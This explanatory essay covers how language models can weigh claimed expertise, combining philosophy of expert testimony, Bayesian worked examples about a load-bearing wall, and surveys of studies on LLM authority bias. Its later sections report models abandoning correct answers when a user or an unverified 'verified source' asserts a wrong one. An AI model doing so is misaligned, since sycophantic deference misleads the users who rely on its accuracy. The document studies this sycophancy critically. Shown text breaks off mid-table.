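# How a language model could tell genuine expertise from claimed expertise

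## The problem of recognising an expert, and why models face it

Recognising expertise means telling people who know a field from people who only say they do. The problem belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people learn from other people. Plato was already asking how anyone could tell a real doctor from a false one. The problem matters because nobody can check most of what they rely on. A patient who takes a pill and a juror who believes a forensic witness both rely on reasoning they couldn't fully follow.

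Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly face the same problem. Users tell them their professions, paste in specialists' opinions and ask them to read web pages by people with credentials. Accepting all of this would lead a model to repeat the errors of anyone who claims a title, but rejecting all of it would discard a lot of good information. Genuine expertise is a large body of true belief in a field, with the skill to answer new questions in it correctly. Invoked expertise is expertise that someone claims in the text, for themselves or a third party, whether or not the claim is true.

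Suppose a user planning a renovation writes, "I am a structural engineer with twenty years' practice," and adds that the wall between the kitchen and the living room carries no load and can come out. A load-bearing wall holds up the floor or roof above it, and removing one without replacing the support can bring the ceiling down. In deciding whether to help plan the work, the model has only the user's statements about their experience and the wall to go on.

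### What makes someone an expert

Much of the later discussion starts from the definition the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave in *Experts* (2001). He sets aside people whose expertise is mainly a matter of performance, such as violinists and billiards players, and defines the cognitive expert, whose expertise consists in knowledge. Such a person has more true beliefs about the field than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. An expert must also hold a substantial body of truths, a threshold Goldman concedes is vague, because someone who avoids a few false beliefs that nearly everyone else holds is still no expert. Finally, an expert must be able to work out true answers to new questions by drawing on the right part of what they know or the right outside source. Someone who had memorised the drawings of a thousand houses but could not make sense of a new one would lack this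 skill.

Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert". Every field has primary questions (does this wall carry a load?) and secondary questions about what the evidence is and how prominent people in the field assess it. Someone who knows the literature thoroughly but is mostly wrong on the primary questions is an expert only in the weak sense.

In *Experts*, a later essay with the same main title as Goldman's, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann argues that true beliefs are not enough to define an expert. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend who is a world-famous mathematician. The friend answers all his questions at once, so Max can produce true mathematical beliefs on demand, but nobody would call him a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines experts as people who have more evidence than most, reason from it better, and reach a sufficient level of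 competence by doing so. That seems right as an account of the word, but someone who only wants a correct answer can rely on Max as long as his friend keeps answering.

Goldman also distinguishes being an expert from having the reputation of one. A reputed expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or not. An unrecognised genius, as Grundmann points out, has the expertise without the reputation, while a charlatan has only the reputation. In *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) cites the philosopher Christoph Jäger's distinction between quacks, who falsely believe that they are competent, and charlatans, who know that they are not. Quacks are probably harder to catch, because they are sincere and no test for lying will expose them.

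### The novice's position

The novice/expert problem is how to judge which supposed expert to believe when one cannot judge the subject oneself. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to rely on them. Experts are much better placed to judge their colleagues, because they can compare what a colleague says with what they know themselves, a method the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. A novice would learn little from this method because, as Grundmann explains, laypeople have few beliefs about a specialised field and those may be badly wrong, so a supposed expert's agreement with them proves nothing.

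Grundmann also separates two tasks that are easy to confuse: telling a genuine expert from a false one, and choosing between two supposed experts who disagree. Goldman wrote mostly about the second. A model answering the user with the wall faces the first, because there is only one speaker to assess.

Goldman argues that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones. He is replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had said that a layperson's trust is blind because the layperson lacks those reasons. Suppose a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. You have more reason to accept it if you recognise the speaker as a mathematics professor than if the speaker is nine years old. This example depends on your already knowing that the speaker is a professor. If a stranger stated the proposition and claimed to be a professor,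 both statements would be unchecked.

Novices struggle to judge experts because much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that only experts can check whether it is true at a given time. Exoteric statements are those that outsiders can check too. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary a novice doesn't understand, while others use plain words but still can't be checked by a novice. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on a particular day in 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether the prediction was correct, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to check by looking up.

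The same is true of the statement about the wall. For most homeowners it is esoteric before the work starts and may become exoteric too late, when the ceiling sags. An engineer's argument for it would probably include both kinds of statement. A homeowner can lift a floorboard and see which way the joists run, but will have much more trouble telling whether the roof's weight reaches the wall by some other route.

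Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to decide whom to trust, and he does not claim that the list is complete:

- Arguments: the novice can watch rival experts debate and notice which of them has an answer to the other's points, even without being able to judge the answers.
- Agreement of other experts: the novice can find out which side the rest of the field takes, though extra voices add weight only if they do more than echo one another.
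- Appraisals and credentials: people competent to assess an expert may already have done so, and degrees, licences and professional accreditation record their verdicts.
- Interests and biases: an expert who gains from a particular answer deserves less trust on that question than one who does not.
- Track records: the novice can compare what the expert said in the past with what turned out to be true, and Goldman thinks that this may be the best source of the five.

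The list does not include the speaker's own claim to be an expert. Grundmann explains that we learn very little by asking supposed experts whether they are genuine, because false or overconfident experts would also say yes.

### What a language model has to go on

A model receives text, and sometimes images or sound, usually with no proof of who produced it. It does get some information about how the text reached it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source: system (OpenAI itself), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool (the output of a program, such as a web search). OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, a change it announced in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more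 capable and beneficial AI*.

The application, not the model, attaches these labels. The label "user" therefore identifies the channel a message came through, but not the profession of whoever typed it. A person may not have typed it at all, since OpenAI also lets developers use the user label as a catch-all for data. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, says that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves.

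The labels do settle whose instructions count. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool output no authority by default, so a model should not follow a command just because it appears in a web page. But a source can be believable without having the authority to give instructions, as a thermometer is when it provides the best evidence of the temperature. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Claude should treat instructions inside a document as information about the document, and should trust the contents according to their source, so a well-established programming tool deserves more trust than an unreliable website.

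Expertise can enter the text in several ways, and each raises different doubts. In first-person attribution, the user claims expertise, as in "I am a structural engineer," and the claim may be false. In third-person attribution, the user ascribes it to somebody else, as in "My brother-in-law is a structural engineer, and he says the wall can go." Even if the user is honest, the brother-in-law may not be an engineer, or he may have attached a condition that the user left out, such as putting in a beam first.

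A model can also encounter expertise in a retrieved document or a tool's output, such as a web page by a chartered engineer on how to recognise a load-bearing wall. A model with a search tool has a better chance of checking this expertise, because it can look up information about a named author. But the page can only describe walls in general, since its author has never seen the wall in question.

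Anthropic also lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, tell the model to trust what users say about their occupation. This is the closest the model gets to outside confirmation. An engineering firm that gives the model only to its own logged-in staff has good grounds for such an instruction. The model still sees only text, but the instruction comes from a party that could have checked users' occupations and has accepted some responsibility for how people use the product.

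A model can make two kinds of error when someone invokes expertise. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Authority bias is giving a source's stated status more weight than it warrants. A real engineer's opinion about a wall does deserve extra weight, so a model that gives it some is not biased. Either error can occur without the other. A model that drops a correct answer because a user with no stated background says "I don't think so" is sycophantic, but it isn't deferring to authority. If the user thinks the wall is structural and the model overrules them only because they mention that some professor disagrees, the model shows authority bias while disagreeing with its user.

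When a user claims to be an expert, a model may agree because of the claimed expertise or because of a tendency to please the user. Researchers can separate these causes by attributing the opinion to a third party. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to multiple-choice questions stating that a person of a certain rank favoured a particular answer, without giving reasons. Across the 11 models they tested, wrong endorsements generally did more harm when the stated rank was higher.

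### Expert or not, right or wrong

"Is this person an expert?" and "is this claim true?" are different questions, and the answers can combine in four ways. In the case of the wall they look like this:

- A genuine expert who is right: the user is a structural engineer, and the wall carries nothing.
- A genuine expert who is wrong: the user is a structural engineer and has missed something, perhaps a later alteration upstairs that now rests on the wall.
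- A pretender who is wrong: the user has never practised engineering, and the wall is holding up the floor above.
- A pretender who happens to be right: the user has never practised engineering, but the wall is a light partition and can safely go.

The philosopher Michel Croce, whose work Time summarises, distinguishes between different reasons experts go wrong. In an honest error, the expert had reasons that met the field's standards and claimed no more confidence than they supported, but was still mistaken. Rogue experts have stopped matching their confidence to the evidence. Croce's examples include Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel prize in 2008 for discovering HIV and later supported homeopathy. Trespassers have real expertise in one field and speak with the same assurance in another. For example, an electrical engineer with twenty years' practice could send a message about the wall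 that was nearly true but left out the word that mattered.

An example with invented figures shows how much the two questions can differ. Suppose 100 users send the engineer's message about 100 different walls. Eighty are structural engineers, and 72 of them are right. Twenty are pretenders, and 10 of them are right because plenty of interior walls carry no load. A model that believes everybody accepts 18 false claims, 8 from engineers and 10 from pretenders. A second model identifies engineers perfectly, believes all of them, and concludes that every pretender is wrong. It accepts the 8 false claims from engineers and rejects 10 true ones from pretenders, so it also makes 18 mistakes. The 10 rejections are safer mistakes, since keeping a wall needlessly hurts nobody, but the second model is no more accurate than the first.

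The mistake is treating a false credential as evidence about the wall. Learning that the user is not an engineer removes a reason to believe the claim but gives hardly any reason to believe the opposite. A sensible model would ignore the first sentence of the message and judge the second as if the user had claimed no expertise.

Even a perfect detector of expertise would not show whether the engineer has looked at the house. Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. You have some reason to believe the speaker until you open your eyes and see that they are wearing a blindfold. A structural engineer relying on a photograph, or on a memory of the house from years ago, is not much better placed than that speaker, however much expertise they gained in their twenty years.

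## How much evidence a claim of expertise carries

In the message about the wall, the user claims to be a structural engineer and says the wall carries no load. Probability theory shows how much the first claim should increase a model's confidence in the second. Most of the figures below are invented, but working through them shows which facts should make a model more or less confident.

### From the claim to the speaker

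Evidence supports a claim when the evidence is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model about removing walls, and 100 of them are structural engineers. Half of the engineers mention their profession, which makes 50 true claims. Of the other 900 people, 5% say they are engineers, which makes 45 false claims. The chance that a claimant is genuine, g, is therefore 50 out of 95, or 0.53. The claim raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.53 because engineers are ten times as likely as other people to make it.

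If other people made the claim as often as engineers do, there would be 450 false claims alongside the 50 true ones. Then g would be 0.10, the value the model could have assumed before the user mentioned a profession. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the claim would carry no evidence.

A pretender can type "I am a structural engineer" as easily as an engineer can, and adding "with twenty years' practice" takes only a few more keystrokes. The claim is evidence only while few pretenders make it. If models became much more helpful to anyone who made the claim, more people would make it, and g would fall towards 0.10.

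In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Guerrero sees the same weakness in the cues people use face to face, such as dress, vocabulary and a confident manner. These cues often work, but everyone knows what they are, so salespeople and coached witnesses can reproduce them. Guerrero adds that coaching has almost unlimited scope when the audience can't follow the content, because the speaker can learn to respond confidently to every objection without having a real answer. Some industries have gone further and set up their own "peer-reviewed" journals, though this costs money, while typing a claim of expertise into a chat window is free.

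### From the speaker to the statement

A genuine expert may be wrong and a pretender may be right, so g is not yet the chance that the statement about the wall is true. On a yes/no question, the reliability of the statement, r, is a weighted average:

r = g × (expert accuracy) + (1 − g) × (non-expert accuracy)

If the speaker is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the likelihood ratio of the statement is r/(1 − r).

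Suppose the user has mentioned another wall directly above this one, so the model starts with a probability of only 0.20 that the lower wall carries no load. It puts g, the probability that the user is an engineer, at 0.3. It assumes that engineers get such questions right 85% of the time and that everyone else guesses and is right 50% of the time. Then r, the probability that the user is right, is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.605, and the likelihood ratio is 0.605/0.395, or 1.53. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.25 to 1. Multiplying by 1.53 gives odds of 0.38 to 1, or a probability of 0.28.

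If it were certain that the user was an engineer, r would be 0.85 and the same statement would raise the model's belief to 0.59. The table gives the results for several values of g, with everything else unchanged.

| Chance that the speaker is genuine (g) | Likelihood ratio of the statement | Belief that the wall carries nothing, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
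| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.28 |
| 0.53 | 2.2 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 0.59 |

More than half of the increase comes after g passes 0.53, so a half-convincing claim of expertise counts less than half as much as a verified one. The table also gives a measure of authority bias. A model that answers 0.59 when g is 0.3 has treated an unverified engineer as a verified one.

The 85% is an assumption too. Mizrahi argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak, because studies of expert performance suggest that an expert's judgment often does not make a claim significantly more likely to be true. This sweeping conclusion surely holds better in some fields than in others. But if engineers were right about walls only 60% of the time, a verified engineer would raise the model's belief to 0.27, slightly less than the unverified one did above.

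### Competence and honesty

Pretenders may mean to mislead, and so do worse than guess. Suppose they are right only 20% of the time. With g still at 0.3, r falls to 0.395 and the likelihood ratio to 0.65. The model's belief that the wall carries nothing then drops from 0.20 to 0.14, so the message is now evidence against what it asserts. With these figures, that happens whenever g is below 0.46. Ignoring a false credential and judging the claim afresh is therefore the right policy only when the pretender is guessing rather than trying to deceive.

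Being wrong 80% of the time takes some knowledge, though, because a person who knows nothing about the wall is right half the time even if they say the opposite of what they believe. In *The appeal to expert opinion*, Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) therefore treat expertise and trustworthiness as separate quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them. Expertise determines whether the source's beliefs are accurate or random, and trustworthiness determines whether the source reports those beliefs or asserts the opposite. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing they found an expert-endorsed claim broadly matched the network's predictions.

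A speaker can have expertise without being trustworthy. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but recommends the wrong kind because she has a surplus to sell. If a verified engineer forms the right opinion 85% of the time but has a 30% chance of asserting the opposite of what they believe, their statements are true 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of the time. The model's belief about the wall would then rise to 0.31, hardly more than it did for a speaker whose profession was probably invented.

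Most people with something to sell, however, say whatever helps the sale rather than always saying the opposite of what they believe. In *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, Young and de‐Wit (2025) built a network for this case, with politicians in mind. In their network, a fully biased source asserts what suits its side whether or not it is true, while an impartial source's accuracy depends only on its expertise.

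The pretenders might instead be builders who want the job and tell every client that the wall can be removed. If only 20% of such walls are free of load, these builders are right 20% of the time, just like the deceivers. But they would say the same thing whether or not the wall carried a load, so their statement isn't evidence either way. With these builders in place of the deceivers, the model's belief that the wall can be removed rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24, because the speaker might still be an engineer. The simple ratio r/(1 − r) gives the wrong answer here because the builders are always right about one kind of wall and always wrong about the other. If the speaker said that the wall must stay, the model could take the statement as seriously as a verified engineer's, because no builder of this kind would say so. Young and de-Wit's network likewise makes sources more persuasive when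 they speak against their own side.

### How an implausible statement lowers trust in its source

So far g has stayed fixed while the model assessed the statement. But a statement is also evidence about the person who makes it. Someone who says the Earth is flat gives you a reason to doubt their expertise in astronomy.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a simple model of this in 2003, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out and compare with a rival. In it a reliable source always tells the truth, and an unreliable one asserts the claim at random with probability a, usually 0.5. Call the listener's prior belief in the claim h and prior trust in the source t. When the source asserts the claim, trust becomes:

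new trust = (h × t) / (h × t + (1 − t) × a)

The numerator is the probability that the source is reliable and the claim is true, since a reliable source asserts only true claims. The denominator adds the probability that the source is unreliable and asserts the claim. Trust in the source falls when h is smaller than a, that is, when a reliable source would have been less likely than an unreliable one to make the claim.

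With h at 0.2, t at 0.3 and a at 0.5, trust halves to 0.15, but belief in the claim rises from 0.20 to 0.32. Both changes are reasonable because the listener has learned about both the wall and the speaker. The lower trust applies to the speaker's next statement. Using it to discount the current one again would count the same implausibility twice.

The philosopher Erik Olsson's rival model replaces the choice between reliable and random with a range of possible accuracies, from always right to always wrong. The listener's average over that range takes the place of r. If the average is below 0.5, the listener treats the source as anti-reliable, taking its statements as evidence for the opposite.

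People seem to use a source's reliability to judge a claim, and also use the claim to judge how reliable the source is. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium" and attributed them to either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable sources made claims more convincing by 1.8 points on average, and unreliable sources made them less convincing by 0.7. In a companion experiment, unexpected claims lowered the rated reliability of their source by 1.1 points, while expected claims raised it by about half a point. A replication with new participants confirmed all of these effects except that of unexpected claims, which lowered reliability ratings by only 0.2 points, and the data were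 inconclusive about whether they had any effect.

The drop in belief after hearing from an unreliable source fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. Whether the drop is reasonable depends on why the source is unreliable. An addict who recommends valium may have a motive to do so, but someone who is merely ignorant gives no reason to believe the opposite of what they say.

### Whether such updating entrenches mistakes

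A listener who judges sources this way and is confidently wrong will distrust the people who could correct the mistake. Suppose the wall bears no load, but the language model has misread the floor plan and gives that only a 0.02 chance. An engineer says, truthfully, that the wall can be removed. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust in the engineer falls from 0.30 to 0.02, while belief in the claim rises only from 0.02 to 0.04. The language model will then give almost no weight to anything else the engineer says.

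Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, tested how much damage the strategy does. They simulated communities of agents who all started undecided about a single claim and received imperfect evidence about it. Some agents judged each source by how plausible its reports seemed. Others assumed every source was right 66% of the time and never revised that figure. After 50 rounds, both kinds were about equally accurate. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) had already found the same for single agents in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*.

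Judging sources by plausibility did produce polarisation, with some members of a community becoming almost certain that the claim was true and others almost certain that it was false. Among agents who never communicated, only those who judged by plausibility polarised. When agents could communicate, both kinds of agent polarised, and communication mattered more than the method of judging sources. Giving up the strategy would therefore not remove polarisation. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people's beliefs can also diverge simply because they start with different opinions of their sources, even if their views on the question do not affect how they weigh the evidence.

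Another reply is that lost trust can recover. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, suppose a listener gives a claim a 0.3 chance of being true and each source a 0.3 chance of being reliable. When one source asserts the claim, trust in that source falls to 0.20. It rises to 0.28 when a second, independent source agrees, and to 0.34, higher than at the start, when a third does. Madsen and colleagues found the same fall and recovery in people's judgments, and trust fell again when participants learned that the sources had the same poor training.

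These replies are more reassuring about mild errors than about confident ones. The simulated agents initially gave the claim a probability of 0.5, so they had no mistaken belief to correct. A model that starts at 0.02 would need seven independent sources, each trusted at 0.3, before it thought the claim more likely true than false, and in a conversation with one user it usually has only one. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither formal model solves the "bootstrapping" problem of gaining knowledge from testimony when nothing outside the exchange establishes how reliable the source is.

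### Experts with reasons to mislead

The calculations treat dishonesty as one more probability. Guerrero thinks that philosophers have treated it as too much of an exception. Their standard example of learning from others is a stranger giving directions, who has no special expertise and no reason to lie. Much of what people learn from experts comes in what he calls strategic expertise contexts, which meet four conditions:

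- One party knows far more than the other, and both are aware of it.
- The gap comes from expertise.
- The expert's interests differ to some extent from the listener's.
- The difference gives the listener at least some reason not to trust the expert completely.

Patients, clients and car owners are all in this position. Guerrero argues that in such settings, accepting what an expert says without further support does not give the listener knowledge, even if it is true, because the listener could so easily have believed a falsehood instead.

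A language model may know more about load-bearing walls than its user does. But a user who mentions a profession often wants something from the model, and so may have a motive to mislead it. Motives can also favor honesty. A homeowner who will sleep under the ceiling has little to gain from misleading anyone about what holds it up, while a contractor who is paid to finish by Friday may have more reason to.

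Guerrero separates four questions: whether the person is an expert, whether they are more expert than a rival, whether they are sincere, and whether a particular statement of theirs is likely to be true. A test that helps with one may be useless for another. For example, a licence is evidence of expertise but little evidence of sincerity. Disclosing a conflict of interest is relevant to sincerity, but it doesn't show that someone is an expert. Evidence of a good track record can help with all four questions, but outsiders can rarely get it.

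### What each test contributes

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman does not explain how to combine his five sources of evidence. They suggest that the basic idea is to prefer the expert who scores higher on the other tests and is not likely to be biased. The arithmetic above shows why adding up the scores would go wrong. If a speaker is as likely to assert the opposite of their belief as to report it, r is 0.5 however competent they are, so more degrees will not raise it.

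It is better to ask which quantity a test informs:

| Test | Quantity it informs |
|---|---|
| Credentials and reputation | g, the chance that the speaker is genuine |
| Quality of argument and expert manner | g, with a discount for what a pretender can rehearse |
| Answers to probing questions | g |
| Track record | The speaker's accuracy, whatever their title; past deceptions bear on honesty |
| Interests and biases | Honesty |
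| Agreement among experts | Belief in the claim, to the extent that the experts are independent |
| The model's own knowledge | Prior belief in the claim and, through plausibility, trust in the speaker |

Estimating these quantities is the hard part. Hahn and colleagues use a pregnancy test to show how to do it. The manufacturer tries the test on many women, pregnant and not, waits to see who was pregnant, and counts how often the test was right. Doing the same for claims of expertise would mean collecting many messages from self-described engineers, finding out which senders were engineers, and checking whether they were right about the walls. A company that runs a chatbot could do some of this, but the model in the conversation usually can't. It lacks data on what share of its users are engineers and how often the others pretend to be, and it seldom gets a report of how the work turned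 out. Figures from one setting also may not apply to another, since pretenders are probably rarer among people planning a kitchen than among people asking for something a model would normally refuse.

When no record exists, Hahn and colleagues say one can either judge the source by the plausibility of what it says, with the risks described above, or assume that unknown sources are moderately reliable. Their figure of 66% would raise the model's belief about the wall from 0.20 to 0.33. That figure may be too high for a stranger with a motive and too low for a verified engineer, but often the exact number doesn't change the decision. If pretenders only guess, any g between 0.10 and 0.53 leaves the model's belief between 0.22 and 0.35. Throughout that range, the wall is more likely than not to be holding something up, so someone should inspect it before the work starts.

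## How models respond when expertise is invoked

By the arithmetic above, an unverified title should move a model's answer a little, and a verified one much more. Researchers have measured how far titles move real models' answers, mostly by asking a question with a known answer, adding a sentence in which a person or source favours one answer, and counting how often the model's answer changes. The researchers invent these endorsers, so the experiments test invoked expertise.

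### Titles attributed to somebody else

Mammen and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on algebra, law and medicine from four existing test sets. They gave each model each question nine times: once alone, four times with a line endorsing the correct option, and four times with a line endorsing a wrong one. The four endorsements of each kind were attributed to people of four different ranks, which for medicine were first-year medical student, third-year medical student, chief resident (a senior doctor in specialist training) and board-certified physician.

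One of the 11 models was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, meaning that its developers trained it to imitate a much larger model. It has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table shows its accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from medical exams.

| Endorser | Endorsement correct | Endorsement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| First-year medical student | 0.416 | 0.524 |
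| Third-year medical student | 0.494 | 0.510 |
| Chief resident | 0.659 | 0.450 |
| Board-certified physician | 0.924 | 0.187 |

The model's accuracy fell by 0.019 when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 0.356 when a physician did. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident, concentrating its probability on fewer options, while the student's made it less confident.

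These effects correspond poorly to real differences in competence. A chief resident is already a doctor, yet a physician's wrong endorsement did almost four times as much damage as a chief resident's. At the lowest level of expertise, the model did worse when the first-year student was right than when the student was wrong. Mammen and colleagues describe the effect of the student's correct endorsement as near zero, but their table shows a loss of 0.127. The model seems to have treated the student's endorsement as evidence against an answer, which would make sense only if first-year students did worse than guessing. Two of Google's Gemma models showed the same pattern.

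All 11 models were small, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters before it had written anything, so even the "reasoning" models could not work through the problem in writing first, as they normally do. On the algebra questions, which have five options, the models scored between 0.18 and 0.36 unaided, while guessing would score about 0.20. Mammen and colleagues found that endorsements swayed the models most in algebra, but this is weak evidence of authority bias, because a model that hardly knows the answer has good reason to take a hint.

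Adding a line to the prompt can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA rose by 0.181 after a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) sets out a cleaner design for cases where a model revises an answer after seeing another assistant's. It separately measures how much answers change anyway, how much they change when an anonymous assistant disagrees, and how much an expert label adds.

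### When following a title pays

Deferring to a title can make a model more accurate. In the table, a physician's correct endorsement raised accuracy by 0.381, slightly more than a wrong one lowered it. If the physician's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions, the endorsements improve the model's overall accuracy whenever the physician is right more than 48% of the time. With a physician who is right 85% of the time, the model would score 0.81, compared with 0.54 without endorsements.

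The result changes when the title may be false. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that only 30% of the people described as physicians really are physicians, and the rest guess among the four options. The endorsements are then right 43% of the time, and the model scores 0.50, slightly worse than if it had ignored them. The same deference that helps with verified physicians hurts with unverified ones, and the model can't tell from the endorsement line which kind it is dealing with.

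An experiment in which experts endorse only wrong answers measures the harm of deference but not its benefit. It can show that a model is easy to mislead, but not that the model would do better by trusting experts less.

### Sources described as verified

Some of the largest effects come from a note that names no person at all. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. They then added a note saying that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer, and looked at the questions each model had answered correctly without it. The note flipped 45 to 88% of those answers in seven of the eight models:

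| Model | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% |

The three commercial models, Grok, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, are much more capable than any model Mammen and colleagues tested, so size alone doesn't remove the effect. Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers, with 3.1% wrong without the note and 2.8% with it. However, the scoring program could interpret only 77% of Gemini's answers, compared with more than 90% for every other model. Kumar and Chopra regard Gemini as a real exception because the same wording affected the other seven models.

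The wording of the suggestion also affected the five open models. A hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and the "verified source" flipped the most, though two intermediate wordings did not always fall in the expected order. Nobody had verified anything in this experiment, and a user can type "verified" as easily as "I am a structural engineer".

Citing a more authoritative source can move models further away from a claim. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with sources of increasing authority, up to the World Health Organization. As the source became more authoritative, all four models moved further towards clearly false claims but further away from absolutist ones. Naming a careful organisation may have made the report of an absolutist claim less believable, because such an organisation is unlikely to have made it. That would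 be a sensible response to third-person attribution, where the user may have misreported the expert.

### Experts who vouch for themselves

The evidence conflicts on whether models respond differently to users who call themselves experts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, placed a user's wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When the user stated no expertise, seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 64% of the time on average. The researchers then had the user claim a beginner, intermediate or advanced level in some field; advanced users called themselves experts, researchers or the like. The claimed level changed each model's rate of agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points.

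All seven models had about 7 billion parameters, and some were already old. OPT dates from 2022, and Pythia and Falcon date from 2023. But age cannot explain the whole result, because rank made a large difference to one of the seven, Llama-3.1-8B, in another study. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) used the same four medical ranks as Mammen and colleagues and attributed the same wrong answer to each. When the study attributed the answer to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B. Attributing it to a first-year student had almost no effect.

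The baseline for those figures is unclear. Joswin and colleagues say that they tested questions each model had answered correctly without a hint, which would make the baseline 100%, but they also give a baseline of "roughly 60%". If the baseline is 100%, the physician's hint made Llama lose 85% of its correct answers. If the 15% instead refers to all the questions, the net loss is about 75% of the correct answers. For Gemma, the corresponding losses are 66% and about 43%. The choice of baseline changes the size of the effect but not the order of the ranks.

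Joswin and colleagues offer three reasons why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues:

- Labels such as "a capable in econometrics" describe skill but do not carry the standing of an institutional title.
- Wang and colleagues paired fields with questions at random, so a machine-learning specialist might give an opinion on school biology.
- Anyone can claim expertise for themselves, so models may discount "I am a professor" more than "a professor thinks".

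The third reason seems to conflict with a result in Wang and colleagues' own paper. Their models agreed more with first-person claims than with the same claims in the third person, by 13.6% on average. Both findings could still hold, because a model may agree more readily with the person it is talking to even if that person's rank has little effect on its answer.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, October 2026) helps to separate the three reasons. The study tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions with short answers, phrasing the user's opinion in 21 ways. The models' accuracy differed by at most 0.02 depending on whether users called themselves experts "in this area" or said they were not experts. But when the user attributed a wrong answer to "an expert in this area", average accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.41. The word "expert" is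 equally vague in both claims of expertise, and in both the field matches the question, so neither of the first two reasons can explain the difference, which leaves the third.

How sure the user sounded affected accuracy more than whether they claimed expertise. Accuracy fell furthest, to 0.28, when the prompt said "we think the answer is X" and then asked what "we" think. Seo and colleagues caution that this wording may turn the task into continuing a scene in which the model has already agreed.

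Institutional titles can also make a difference when users claim them for themselves. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) compared users who said they were physicians, nurses, medical students or laypeople across 1.2 million trials. Users challenged correct medical answers with false claims, which a licensed physician had checked for the experiment. Some trials instead put the false claim in the opening question. The five open models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from self-described physicians and 5.1% from laypeople. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for self-described physicians as for laypeople.

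Qualified professionals did not always persuade the models more often than students did. Medical students persuaded the models 8.2% of the time and nurses 5.8%. Two of the five models, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-72B, also gave in to students more often than to physicians. The models may judge nurses to be less competent than students, or they may respond to something in the wording other than competence.

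Kumar and Chopra also tested a user who wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". This raised the share of wrong answers by 20.8 percentage points in GPT-OSS-20B and by only 0.8 in Grok-4.20, but lowered it by 3.1 in GPT-5.4. On the same questions, the "verified source" raised it by 79.3, 79.6 and 34.5 points, respectively. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because "pretty sure" is a hedge and the source note has none. It also doesn't include a user who claims no expertise, so we can't tell how much the words "domain expert" added.

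| Study | How the expertise appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | User, from beginner to advanced, often in another field | Agreement varied by at most 4.4 points |
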